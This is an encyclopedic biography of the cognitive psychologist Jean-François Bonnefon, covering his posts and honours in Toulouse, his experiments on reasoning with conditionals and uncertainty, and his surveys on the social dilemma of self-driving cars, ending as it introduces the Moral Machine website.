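# Jean-François Bonnefon: from the psychology of reasoning to machine ethics

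## Training, posts and honours

Jean-François Bonnefon (born 1973) is a French cognitive psychologist who works in Toulouse. He holds the grade of research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and since 2024 he has run the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse (IAST), an interdisciplinary social science institute. He first studied the psychology of reasoning, in particular how people draw conclusions from "if" sentences and from uncertain information. He is best known for his research on the ethics of self-driving cars with the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and the psychologist Azim Shariff. His Toulouse School of Economics staff profile, *Jean-François Bonnefon*, also emphasises this work and gives his publication count as more than 100.

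The psychology of reasoning is the experimental study of how people draw conclusions from the information they have. Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave when their decisions have moral consequences. A trolley-type dilemma is a forced choice in which some people will die unless someone else dies in their place. The name goes back to a thought experiment by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a runaway tram must steer towards either five workers on one track or one on another. In experiments with such dilemmas, the utilitarian choice is the one that saves the most lives, even if it sacrifices someone.

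Not all philosophers accept this use of Foot's story. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, argues that it is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never meant it as one. According to Ladd, experimental philosophers and the general press adopted the story but neglected the questions behind it: whether our moral judgments are consistent, whether they can be true or false at all, and how to analyse an action. The objection concerns what the experiments can tell philosophers. Psychologists, including Bonnefon, mostly use "trolley problem" for any choice with this structure.

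On his website, Bonnefon describes himself as a cognitive psychologist by training who has held research positions in computer science, psychology and economics departments. Apart from a year in the United States, he did all of this in one city and with one employer, which was possible because of how French institutions work.

### From mathematics to the CNRS

Bonnefon began with mathematics and then switched to psychology. Along the way, according to a 2008 CNRS portrait, he discovered how much the tools of artificial intelligence could do for theory. He took his doctorate in cognitive psychology at the University of Toulouse-2 in 2003. His thesis dealt with non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can make you withdraw a conclusion you had already drawn. (In classical logic, extra premises can only add conclusions.) The CNRS recruited him in 2004.

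The CNRS employs its researchers for life and places them in laboratories, most of which it shares with universities. It has two main grades. Researchers usually enter as *chargé de recherche*, which Bonnefon translates in his English CV as "Junior CNRS Research Scientist", and may later compete for promotion to *directeur de recherche*, or research director. Despite the title, a research director need not direct anything, and the rank is roughly comparable to a full professorship.

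Bonnefon was in the junior grade from 2004 to 2012, and his CV lists two laboratories for those years: CLLE, which works on cognition, language and ergonomics, and IRIT, Toulouse's computer science research institute. According to the CNRS portrait, he was assigned to CLLE and was a permanent guest at IRIT, so he moved between two offices and two scientific communities. This brought him into early contact with logicians who worked on AI.

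Bonnefon told the CNRS that people ought to reason like ideal logicians, judge like infallible statisticians and decide like perfect economists, and that he wanted to understand why they don't. He also asked why humans use their reason so badly when having it burdens them with the knowledge that they will die. The question relates to his research, since from 2009 to 2013 he supervised Bastien Trémolière's doctoral thesis on how thoughts of death impair analytic thinking.

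In 2008 Bonnefon obtained the *habilitation à diriger des recherches* (accreditation to direct research), a degree above the doctorate that France requires for senior scientific positions. The following year he became head of CLLE, a laboratory with a staff of 150 to 200, and he led it until 2014. He was promoted to research director only in 2013, so he ran the laboratory for about four years while still in the junior grade. This was possible because a CNRS grade is separate from the office of laboratory director.

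### Toulouse School of Economics and IAST

In 2015 he left CLLE for the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) and the Toulouse School of Management, while remaining a CNRS research director. He had previously taught psychology students psychometrics and dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast intuition and slower deliberation. Since 2017 he has taught economics undergraduates about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding any option. He has also taught them introductory psychology since 2022.

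Toulouse School of Management's staff page, *Jean-François Bonnefon*, gives his research area as "Finance". The label has some basis, though it looks like a clerical error. IAST's *Activity Report 2025* lists an experimental paper on the moral preferences of investors, which Bonnefon and three co-authors published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in January 2025.

He spent twelve months in 2018 and 2019 as a visiting scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The career listing in Toulouse School of Economics (TSE)'s *Jean-François Bonnefon* describes this as a sabbatical. In 2019 he began chairing a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility, which finished its work in 2020. He also sat on the national committee that evaluates CNRS researchers from 2016 to 2018 and chaired TSE's ethical review board from 2016 to 2020.

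IAST is the institution Bonnefon has been closest to since before the move, having joined its steering committee in 2011. It is legally a "sheltered" foundation, meaning that it operates under a larger one, in this case the foundation that supports TSE. It brings people from several disciplines together in one building to study human behaviour. It hired 110 young researchers on fellowships between 2012 and 2025, and also brings in visitors and speakers. It spent about €3.4 million in 2025 and is small compared with TSE.

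Bonnefon has held two offices at IAST, first as scientific director and later as director. He was scientific director from 2021 until February 2023, when Jonathan Stieglitz took over the post (IAST, *Activity Report 2024*). The director at that time was Ingela Alger, who had succeeded Paul Seabright. Alger left the post in August 2024, and Bonnefon succeeded her in September. He also succeeded her as head of the Department of Social and Behavioral Sciences at the Toulouse School of Economics, which announced both appointments in *Jean-François Bonnefon* (2024).

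The department was then very new. TSE had decided to create it in 2023, and its structure and governance took shape over the following year. It is meant to give anthropologists, biologists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists a permanent place in what had been a school of economics. IAST keeps the fellowships, the visitors and the seed money for riskier projects. In his first foreword as director, Bonnefon wrote that ideas take root in the department but are first dreamed up at IAST. He also acknowledged the practical difficulty of keeping staff from drifting apart while the department is growing and each discipline may have only a handful of permanent members.

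He appears to still hold both directorships in late 2026. He signed the foreword to IAST's report on 2025 as director, and TSE's staff profile and his website list him in both posts. His CV still lists him as leader, since 2021, of IAST's Expanded Morality team, which studies how moral concern has spread to distant strangers, animals, companies and intelligent machines. However, the psychologist Catherine Molho, who arrived in September 2024, now leads that team.

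### The chair in moral AI

Since 2019 Bonnefon has held a chair at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute. ANITI is one of four interdisciplinary AI institutes that France created under the label "3IA". It brings together companies and researchers from Toulouse's universities and laboratories, and it specialises in AI that people can trust and regulators can certify, which matters in a city that builds aircraft. A chair there is a fixed-term research programme with its own funding, not a professorship, and Bonnefon remained a CNRS employee at TSE while holding it. The institute began with 24 chairs, according to slides it presented in 2019. Most of the holders were mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers.

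The chair's original aim was narrow. In its first list of chairs, ANITI (2019) described a project to measure how ordinary citizens judge solutions to problems that involve trade-offs, such as the trolley problem, and to apply this to the design of autonomous vehicles. The project in effect continued Bonnefon's work with Rahwan and Shariff.

The chair's scope soon became much wider. ANITI later described its subject as how people and machines behave towards one another whenever a decision raises a moral question. One project is still about cars, and specifically how people want self-driving vehicles to distribute risk among road users. Other projects are on whether people trust machines as partners in cooperation, what social status they give machines, and whether they would let a machine assess their morals. In two more, the team uses machine learning to study the implicit attitudes of judges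 and people's prejudices about other people's faces.

The co-chairs on that page are Ingela Alger, the economist whom Bonnefon later succeeded at IAST, and Daniel Chen, also a CNRS researcher at TSE. Chen publishes a great deal on how judges reach decisions, which presumably explains the project on judges. Bonnefon's CV shows that Zoe Purcell and Bence Bago, whom the page lists as PhD students, were post-doctoral researchers from 2020 to 2023.

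The chair continued after its first term. In 2023 the French state opened a competition to turn its AI institutes into "AI Clusters", with a separate first round for the four existing institutes, according to the *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster* from ANR, the national research funding agency. ANITI won cluster status in 2024. It had meanwhile invited proposals for new four-year chairs starting in 2024, and an international jury chose 18 out of 51, by ANITI's count. IAST's report on 2024 lists Bonnefon's chair in moral AI among the awards and appointments, with the dates 2024–2028, so the chair has about two years left. The page that names Alger and Chen as co-chairs lists no publication later than 2021 and probably describes the first term.

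Both ANITI and Microsoft funded this line of research. The grant list in Bonnefon's French CV includes a Microsoft-funded project on the morality of AI-based agents, which he led from 2018 to 2020. Most of the other funders on the list are public bodies.

### Honours and editorial work

His best-known honour is the CNRS bronze medal, which he received in 2008. The CNRS gives the bronze medal to researchers whose first work has established them as specialists in their field, and silver and gold medals to researchers at later stages of their careers. The bronze medal is also meant to encourage recipients to continue research that is going well, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Maxime Derex awarded CNRS 2026 Bronze Medal* (2026). Derex, who studies how culture evolves, was a post-doctoral researcher with Bonnefon from 2017 to 2019. The CNRS (2026) announced in July 2026 that he was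 one of two bronze medallists from the Toulouse region.

Bonnefon lists his honours in full only in his French CV. In 2009 the City of Toulouse gave him its research award, the *Lauriers de la Recherche*. That year the CNRS also granted him its scientific excellence bonus, a supplement to a researcher's pay, which it renewed in 2013 and 2017. TSE gave him its Outstanding Vitae Award in 2016 and 2022; judging by its name, the award recognises a researcher's whole record. The Toulouse School of Management credits the medal and the bonus to a "National Committee for Scientific Research", but both came from the CNRS, the National Centre for Scientific Research. His latest distinction is the renewed ANITI chair, and IAST's list of awards for 2025 has nothing new for him.

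Oddly, little of this list concerns the research that made him famous. The medal and the city's award came years before he published on self-driving cars, and the other prizes were given for his general record. Bonnefon counts a 2018 keynote lecture at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence as recognition for the later work. The conference is one of the main scientific meetings in AI, and its speakers are not usually psychologists. The lecture was about the Moral Machine, the website on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare.

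He has also done a good deal of editing, mainly for *Cognition*, a leading journal of cognitive science. He was an associate editor there from 2011 to 2015 and senior associate editor in 2016 and 2017. Some online biographies, including the one at the Toulouse School of Management, still list him in the senior role. He later returned as guest editor of a special issue on morality and AI and wrote its editorial, which appeared in October 2025.

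Most of his other editorial posts have been in his first field, the psychology of reasoning. He joined the board of *Thinking & Reasoning* in 2011, guest-edited an issue of that journal and one of *Argument & Computation* in 2013, and sat on the board of *Cognitive Science* from 2015 to 2020.

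## Research on how people reason

Bonnefon told *Le Monde* that he gave up mathematics because France's preparatory classes in the subject led to jobs he did not want (Herzberg, 2018, *Jean-François Bonnefon trace sa route en toute autonomie*). He then spent a year sampling biology, languages, classics and psychology. He chose psychology after a course in cognitive psychology, where he learned that some psychologists study how people do mathematics and logic.

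For his master's research, around 1998, Bonnefon tested on people a logic that two Toulouse AI researchers, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, had invented for machines. He told Herzberg that he could not follow their work and that they were incredibly patient with him. Dubois and Prade both attended his dissertation defense, which was unusual for a master's student.

### Rules with exceptions

Dubois and Prade's possibilistic logic deals with rules that usually hold but have exceptions. *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, by Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste, gives an example. People who don't brush their teeth every day usually get severe cavities, and Eva doesn't brush hers, so we conclude that she has cavities. Then we learn that her drinking water contains a lot of chlorine, which in the example is good for teeth, and we become less sure. This is non-monotonic reasoning, which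 was later the subject of Bonnefon's doctoral thesis.

In possibilistic logic, each situation has a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, roughly a measure of how unsurprising it would be. A broad description is as possible as the most possible situation that fits it. The rule "if A, then normally B" holds when "A and B" is more possible than "A and not B", or in symbols:

Π(A ∧ B) > Π(A ∧ ¬B)

An example with invented numbers shows how new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. Suppose that for people who don't brush, cavities have possibility 1 with ordinary water and 0.6 with chlorinated water, while healthy teeth have possibility 0.2 with ordinary water and 0.6 with chlorinated water. If we know only that Eva doesn't brush, the highest possibility is 1 for cavities and 0.6 for healthy teeth, so we conclude that she has cavities. If we then learn that her water is chlorinated,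 both possibilities are 0.6, so we withdraw that conclusion even though none of the initial numbers have changed.

Logicians had proposed six patterns, known as System P, as minimum standards for this kind of reasoning. Under one of them, "cautious monotony", if A normally goes with both B and C, then A and B together still normally go with C. For example, if lawyers normally earn a lot and normally don't dye their hair red, then lawyers who earn a lot normally don't dye their hair red.

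Da Silva Neves and colleagues tested whether people with no training in logic respect such patterns. They gave 88 first-year psychology students 46 questions about strangers supposedly picked from a phone book. For example, they asked how possible it was that Simon A. was a vegetarian and enjoyed bullfights, and how possible it was that he was a vegetarian and did not enjoy them. The students marked their answers on a line with no scale marks, or drew an ellipse on it if they had only a rough idea. The researchers used these answers to work out which rules each student accepted, then checked whether students who accepted the premises of a pattern also accepted its conclusion.

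Students who accepted a pattern's premises mostly accepted its conclusion too. By one way of scoring the marks, 61 students accepted both premises about lawyers, and 57 of them accepted the conclusion. Four of the six patterns in System P passed the statistical test, as did two related patterns. The researchers left out one of the remaining two in System P, and the other gave no usable result because no student accepted both its premises and its conclusion.

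This evidence is weaker than it looks. Of the 27 students who rejected at least one premise about lawyers, 19 still accepted the conclusion, presumably because they already had a view about lawyers' hair. The researchers counted these cases against their hypothesis, which made the test stricter. But they tested each pattern with only one set of contents and didn't ask the students to draw any inferences. The experiment shows that the students' beliefs were roughly consistent with System P, but not that they reached those beliefs by reasoning according to it.

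### Model Zero

Uncertain reasoning was a minor topic in the field at the time. Psychologists of reasoning mostly studied deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and wanted to explain why some deductions are harder than others. They mainly disagreed about whether people deduce by applying mental rules or by building mental models of the situation.

In *Le raisonneur et ses modèles*, Bonnefon (2011) deliberately exaggerated this tradition and called the result "Model Zero". Its reasoners don't communicate, never face uncertainty, have no goals or preferences, and are all identical. In an interview with Marmion (2011), *Jean-François Bonnefon : Nous raisonnons rarement de manière logique*, Bonnefon gave an example of the problem. You ask a colleague to a meeting at 6 pm, and he replies that if he goes, nobody will pick up his children from school. A strict logician would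 take this as a yes with an irrelevant remark about the children, while everyone else would understand it as a no.

Bonnefon also objected to psychologists' habit of explaining only the most common answer to a problem. He told Marmion that if 80% of people gave the same response, psychologists looked for the process behind it and assumed that the other 20% had been distracted.

Model Zero is an easy target, and Bonnefon presents it as a fictional theory. He acknowledges that researchers who worked on uncertainty liked to speak of a "new paradigm", while those who worked on deduction saw no need for the term. He also concedes that the new approach had no explanation for some findings that the old one could explain, and that its supporters tolerated this because they no longer thought those findings important.

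One of the book's examples shows how much can depend on communication alone. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants have to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, and the experimenter tells them that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Most people guess something like "even numbers that go up by two". The rule is "increasing numbers", and many people take several attempts to find it or never do. "Up by two" is a sensible guess, even if it looks like poor reasoning, because an experimenter who offers 2, 4, 6 seems to be giving a helpful example. Participants were twice as likely to get the rule at the first attempt when other researchers told them that a computer had picked the numbers at random.

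### Doubt and tact

Bonnefon's early work with the psychologist Denis Hilton makes the same point about the most basic deduction of all. *Modus ponens* is the inference "if A, then C; A; therefore C", and in the earlier studies that Bonnefon and Hilton (2002), in *The suppression of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning*, cite, between 89% and 100% of people accepted it. In 1989, however, the psychologist Ruth Byrne found a way to make people give it up. Consider these premises:

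- If Mary has an essay due, she will study late in the library.
- If the library stays open late, she will study late there.
- Mary has an essay due.

The first and third sentences logically imply that Mary will study late in the library, and the second doesn't change that. Yet people who read all three become reluctant to draw the conclusion. Psychologists call this the suppression of modus ponens.

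Byrne proposed that people merge the two "if" sentences into one: if Mary has an essay and the library is open, she will study there. Bonnefon and Hilton thought people were instead asking why anyone would mention the opening hours. We normally explain what someone does by their goal, and mention a precondition only when it is in doubt. It is odd to say that a man ate because food was available, unless he is a refugee who has been starving for weeks. So a speaker who mentions the opening hours suggests that the library might be closed, and a listener who notices this has good reason to doubt the conclusion.

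To test this, they gave 60 students in Toulouse five short problems and asked them to treat the premises as turns in a conversation. The students rated their confidence in each conclusion from 1 to 7 and said whether the second speaker had meant to convey that the precondition might not hold. The wording of the precondition varied. One version reversed it to "if she studies late at the library, then the library stays open late", which also makes opening hours a requirement but sounds much less like a warning.

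| Wording of the precondition | Mean confidence (out of 7) | Heard a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.57 | – |
| "If she studies late, then the library stays open" | 4.92 | 45% |
| "If the library stays open, then she studies late" | 4.02 | 78.3% |

The reversed wording matters because Byrne and colleagues had later suggested that people mentally turn the original sentence into something equivalent to the reversed one. If so, the two versions should have lowered confidence equally, but they did not. With the original wording, students who heard a doubt rated their confidence in the conclusion at 3.62 on average, while those who heard none rated it at 5.46, about the same as with no precondition.

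Only 13 students were in that last group, and their own answers determined who was in it, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Bonnefon and Hilton also acknowledge that the question about the speaker's intention was a leading one. They reply that the experimenter made sure nobody went back to change a rating, and that a general push towards "yes" would have blurred the differences they found. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, a later paper that draws on the philosophy of language, also explains suppression by the way conversations develop, and keeps the standard notion of deductive validity.

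Attention to what speakers mean can even lead people to accept a conclusion that contradicts the premises. Bonnefon and the psychologist Gaëlle Villejoubert gave the name *Modus Shmollens* to the inference "if x, then y; not y; therefore x". In the example from Bonnefon's book, Rachid and Zoé are listening to a record, and the first premise is that if Mick Jagger sings on a record, it is by the Rolling Stones. Rachid then tells Zoé that this record is not by the Rolling Stones. Most people conclude that Jagger is singing on it. Logically he can't be, but there is little point in denying something unless the listener has a reason to believe it, and Jagger's voice is the only reason the example gives.

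The same two researchers also studied how patients understand their doctors. Psychologists already knew that people infer a higher probability from a phrase such as "you will possibly develop" when a serious illness follows. The usual explanation was that frightening outcomes draw attention to high probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), suggested that patients think the doctor may be trying to be tactful. People often say "possibly" to soften bad news, as in "your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you", where the speaker isn't uncertain. On this account, the worse the news, the more likely patients are to interpret "possibly" as tact and take it to mean "probably".

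In one experiment, 810 French adults imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and that they would "possibly" become deaf. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and these ratings gave a best-fitting probability for "possibly". Participants then said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or being tactful.

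| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting probability, everyone | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17.4% | 60% |
| Best-fitting probability, if tactful | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Best-fitting probability, if unsure | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Among people who interpreted the doctor's "possibly" the same way, the seriousness of the condition made almost no difference to their estimates. The clearest evidence comes from the 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure both times. They put the probability of insomnia at 0.57 and of deafness at 0.56, although they should also have shown the bias if fear alone raised the estimates. One weakness is that the question about tact came last, so some people may have used it to justify a high number they had already given. The overall bias was also small, even though the researchers had excluded 131 people who thought insomnia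 was worse news than deafness.

The result matters in practice because European guidelines at the time recommended describing the risk of side effects in words. A doctor who is unsure may frighten a patient who mistakes the doubt for tact. But patients are right to suspect that tact changes the message. *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* reports three experiments in which speakers who were trying to be polite conveyed a different level of risk from speakers who were trying to inform.

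### Utility conditionals

The example of the colleague with children at school also shows that listeners take account of what people want. In his main theoretical work, *A theory of utility conditionals* (2009), Bonnefon tried to predict the conclusions listeners draw when they do this. Utility is the economist's term for how good or bad something is for a person. A utility conditional is a sentence of the form "if p, then q" in which p, q or both have utility for somebody. "If I eat oysters, I become very sick" is one, and so are threats and promises.

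Take a landlord who tells a tenant: "If you get a dog, I will end your lease." The listener first notes who can bring about each part and who gains or loses by it. Bonnefon summarises this information in what he calls a utility grid. In simplified form, the grid for the threat looks like this:

| Part of the sentence | Who decides | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| You get a dog | Tenant | Landlord loses |
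| I end your lease | Landlord | Tenant loses |

The listener then applies everyday assumptions about how people make decisions, which Bonnefon calls folk axioms. Bonnefon and Sloman (2013) state two of them in *The Causal Structure of Utility Conditionals*. According to "self-interested behaviour", people do what increases their own utility and avoid what decreases it. The tenant would lose the lease by getting a dog, so the tenant will not get one. According to "self-interested attitude", people think that others should benefit them and not harm them. The landlord would be worse off with a dog in the flat, so he thinks the tenant should not get one.

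Neither conclusion follows logically. "If you get a dog, I will end your lease" is compatible with the tenant getting a dog or not getting one. Bonnefon calls such conclusions "paralogical" because people reach them by combining the sentence with their beliefs about how others decide. People reason the same way about promises, where the consequence is a benefit instead of a harm. If the landlord offers a month's free rent for repainting the kitchen, we expect the tenant to repaint it.

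The folk axioms describe what we assume about other people, which may differ from how they really behave. Bonnefon claims that we assume self-interest by default. Plenty of people make sacrifices, though, and a listener who knows that this tenant adores dogs may expect her to move out. Other psychologists reached similar predictions with a different account, in which the listener weighs the benefit of p against the disadvantage of q and also considers how likely q is to follow. Considering that likelihood helps explain why people take little notice of a threat that the speaker can't carry out.

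Bonnefon and the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman found that all of these accounts overlooked whether the action in a conditional causes the outcome. "If he buys this house, then he is rich" can mean that the house will make him rich, because he can resell it for twice the price, or that he must already be rich, because the house costs a fortune. Being rich is a reason to buy the house only in the first case.

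They gave 41 students eight sentences of this kind, each with a short explanation that supported one of the two readings, and asked whether the person would take the action. They scored answers from −5 to +5, with higher numbers indicating more reasoning from self-interest. The average was 2.5 when the action caused the outcome and 0.9 when it was only a sign of it. The explanations might also have changed how likely the outcome itself seemed, so a second experiment, with 38 students, used more uniform wording. The averages were 2.3 and 1.0, and ratings of the outcome's likelihood hardly changed.

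The 2009 theory was therefore incomplete, and Bonnefon and Sloman concluded that any adequate account needs utility, probability and causal structure. Even when the action could not bring about the outcome, people leaned slightly (0.9) towards expecting others to take actions associated with good outcomes.

Other experiments suggested that listeners don't simply read off who gains and who loses, but partly construct the grid themselves. *Utility templates for the interpretation of conditional statements* reports a survey in which people completed sentences, and their answers pointed to four familiar arrangements of people, actions and consequences. Four experiments then showed that when a new situation comes close to one of these arrangements, people reinterpret its details until it fits.

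Psychologists who study arguments from consequences ("don't do that, or this will happen") had tended to work from specific examples. In *Utility conditionals as consequential arguments* (2012), Bonnefon instead used the theory to generate a large set of such arguments and drew his test items from it at random, which makes it harder to pick convenient cases. He had also written a 2010 paper on argument with Iyad Rahwan, later his partner in the research on self-driving cars.

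### Thoughts of death and moral judgement

Around 2012 Bonnefon began to publish on moral dilemmas. Dual-process theory connected this work to his research on reasoning, because psychologists in both fields used it. In the moral version, developed by the psychologist Joshua Greene, people have a quick emotional reaction against harming an innocent person, and overriding it to save the greater number takes mental effort. If so, anything that reduces people's capacity for mental effort should make them less utilitarian.

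Trémolière, De Neys and Bonnefon (2012), in *Mortality salience and morality*, thought that awareness of death might do this. They drew on terror management theory, according to which people reminded of their own mortality work to push the thought away. In the first experiment, 85 people in Toulouse wrote briefly about their own death or about extreme pain, and then judged some dilemmas. In one, a father is hiding from enemy soldiers with his six children. He can keep the family from capture and torture only by covering his crying baby's mouth, which will leave the baby with serious mental and respiratory damage. Nobody dies in these dilemmas, because a death would have reminded the pain group of mortality as well.

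People who had written about death were less likely to find the utilitarian choice acceptable. The two groups did not differ reliably in control versions, such as one in which the father could quiet the baby with a dummy.

The second experiment was meant to measure how much mental effort the thought of death uses up. Participants had to remember a pattern of dots while they judged each dilemma, and the patterns came in three levels of difficulty. These are the percentages of utilitarian answers among the 110 people in the final analysis:

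| Memory task | After writing about pain | After writing about death |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55.0% | 39.5% |
| Hard | 58.7% | 43.2% |
| Very hard | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Thinking about death lowered the figure by roughly 20 points, about as much as the very hard memory task did. The merely hard task had no effect. In an earlier study by Greene and colleagues, a different distracting task slowed people's utilitarian answers but did not make them less common, perhaps because it was not demanding enough. A companion paper, *The grim reasoner*, reports two experiments in which thinking about death also made people worse at logical syllogisms.

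The numbers are striking, but each cell of the table represents only about 18 people, who judged two dilemmas each. The reductions from thoughts of death and from the memory task also added up, which would happen if both drew on the same mental effort but could equally happen if they worked in unrelated ways. Trémolière and colleagues considered other explanations, for example that thoughts of death make people more emotional or more attached to their moral values.

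A failed replication of a related experiment gives more reason to doubt the Toulouse finding. Laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project repeated a classic 1994 experiment on thoughts of death and could not reproduce its effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. That experiment was about how people defend their view of the world, not about moral dilemmas, so the failure does not directly refute the Toulouse finding. But both studies used the same kind of reminder of death, and the Toulouse effect comes from two small samples, so it should be replicated in a large study before anyone relies on it.

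### Reasoning research and public problems

By 2011, Bonnefon was asking what his field was good for. In his interview with Marmion that year, he said that basic research on reasoning had leapt forward, "but to do what?" The 2012 International Congress of Psychology, whose motto was "Psychology serving humanity", gave him an occasion to answer. In *New ambitions for a new paradigm*, Bonnefon (2013) admits that a symposium on reasoning felt rather out of place there.

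Bonnefon looked for traces of reasoning research in three places where he expected to find useful psychology. *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*, a journal devoted to topics of public importance, had published no survey of reasoning in twelve years, and its article on whether the herb ginkgo biloba improves mental abilities did not mention reasoning as one of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's bestseller *Nudge*, which led several governments to use behavioural science, did not mention reasoning research either. He also found no use for it in the United Nations' fact sheets on its development goals. Research on decision-making and on moral judgement was relevant in all three places. Bonnefon concedes that he chose them largely for convenience, so his argument is more a complaint than a systematic measurement, though the pattern is clear.

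He blamed the field's long focus on deduction. A psychologist who treats every statement as either true or false, and as neither good nor bad for anyone, cannot describe how people think about climate change or antibiotics. The same approach cannot explain even a simple inference about a lottery. If a ticket costs 10 euros and offers a 20% chance of winning 1 euro, everyone infers that nobody sensible will buy it, but that inference depends on probability and utility.

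Now that psychologists of reasoning worked with both, Bonnefon wanted them to study health, finance and the environment, and to identify whose thinking goes wrong and in what circumstances. One circumstance he suggested was thinking about death, which now looks like a shaky example. His most radical proposal was to stop trying to keep the field separate from others. Research on reasoning deals with beliefs, decision research with choices, and moral psychology with attitudes about right and wrong, but their methods had become nearly the same. He thought his colleagues should "embrace the identity crisis" and study all three together.

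In his book *Reasoning Unbound* (2017), he argues that people reason best when they are working out what others want, what they will do and whether they can be trusted. He applies this idea to how we judge other people's moral character and how we deceive ourselves about our own, and considers what this means for democracy. The book extends the theory of utility conditionals, which was already about guessing what others will do from what they stand to gain or lose, but it focuses much more on people than on "if" sentences.

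## Self-driving cars and the Moral Machine

Bonnefon's research on self-driving cars grew out of a collaboration with Rahwan and Shariff that did not at first involve cars. Rahwan, a computer scientist, worked at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, then at the MIT Media Lab, and later at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Shariff, a psychologist, ran a laboratory on culture and morality at the University of Oregon and later joined the University of British Columbia.

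### Before the cars

The 2010 paper with Rahwan continued Bonnefon's habit of testing AI researchers' logics on ordinary people. These researchers had proposed rules for deciding which arguments to accept when some arguments defeat others, and they mostly judged the rules by their own intuitions. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, ran experiments instead. One of their examples has three arguments:

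- Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill.
- Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone usage.
- Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

The second argument defeats the first, and the third defeats the second. According to the standard theories, the first argument should then be as strong as it was before the objection. The researchers approached twenty people in places such as offices and shopping malls in Dubai and asked how confident they were in the first argument's conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across six such examples, the average was 5.9 for the first argument alone, 4.0 after the objection, and only 5.2 after the third argument answered the objection. A second study with 47 people also found an incomplete recovery. Perhaps one objection makes people think of others. The researchers suggested that software designed to argue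 with people should avoid raising an objection, even one it can answer.

Shariff joined them for a study of how good answers spread between people. Rahwan had the idea, and Shariff and Bonnefon designed the experiment, according to the University of Oregon's *Brain Drain*. In *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014) gave 100 people questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and participants have to work out the ball's price. Ten cents comes to mind, but the answer is five.

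Participants answered each question five times and earned money for every correct answer. In four of the five sessions, they could see their neighbours' earlier answers from the second round onwards. Correct answers spread in three of these four networks, but on the next question people fell for the tempting answer again, about as often as people who had seen nobody else's answers. They had copied the right answer without learning to distrust their first thought. Each type of network had only one session of 20 people, so the differences between networks are less certain than the failure to learn, which appeared in all of them.

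### The social dilemma

On optimistic projections, self-driving cars could prevent up to 90% of traffic accidents. Some crashes would still happen, and in some of these the car might be able to "choose" whom to hit. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked what people wanted it to do. *Science* published the paper in June 2016. The researchers ran six online surveys with about 1,900 Americans in total, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These are some of the results:

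| People surveyed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should it sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if you imagine a family member riding with you? (median, out of 100) | 19 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects its passengers |
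| 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car? (median, out of 100) | 21 if the law makes it minimise deaths, 59 without such a law |

In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points between ways of programming the car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

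Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person is tempted not to. Cooperating here means riding in a car that minimises deaths. Fewer people would die if everyone did so, but each person is safer in a car that puts its passengers first, whatever others ride in. If both kinds are on sale, most people will choose the one that protects them, even though they would like others to choose the one that minimises deaths.

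Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, as when they require schoolchildren to be vaccinated, but a law could backfire here. Respondents mostly opposed such a law and were much less willing to buy a self-driving car regulated by it. If the law put people off self-driving cars, the crashes those cars would have prevented could kill more people than the law saved.

The purchase figures are guesses about a product nobody could yet buy, and the researchers warned that attitudes so early in a public debate might not last. The claim that everyone would be better off is also a simplification, because someone who travels only by car has little to gain if other people's cars sacrifice their passengers to save pedestrians.

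Bonnefon later suggested in CNRS News' *The Ethics and Morals of Self-driving Cars* (2017) that buyers may confuse their risk relative to other people's in an unavoidable crash with their risk of crashing at all. A car that crashed a tenth as often as a human driver could be much safer for its passengers even if it sometimes sacrificed them. Buyers who think only about the sacrifice may therefore keep driving a more dangerous car.

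### How the Moral Machine works

The surveys could vary only a few features of a crash at a time. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that Bonnefon and his two co-authors met to discuss a follow-up about six months before their *Science* paper came out. Awad and Dsouza, who worked with Rahwan at the MIT Media Lab, then built a website modelled on personality quizzes, hoping people would share it.

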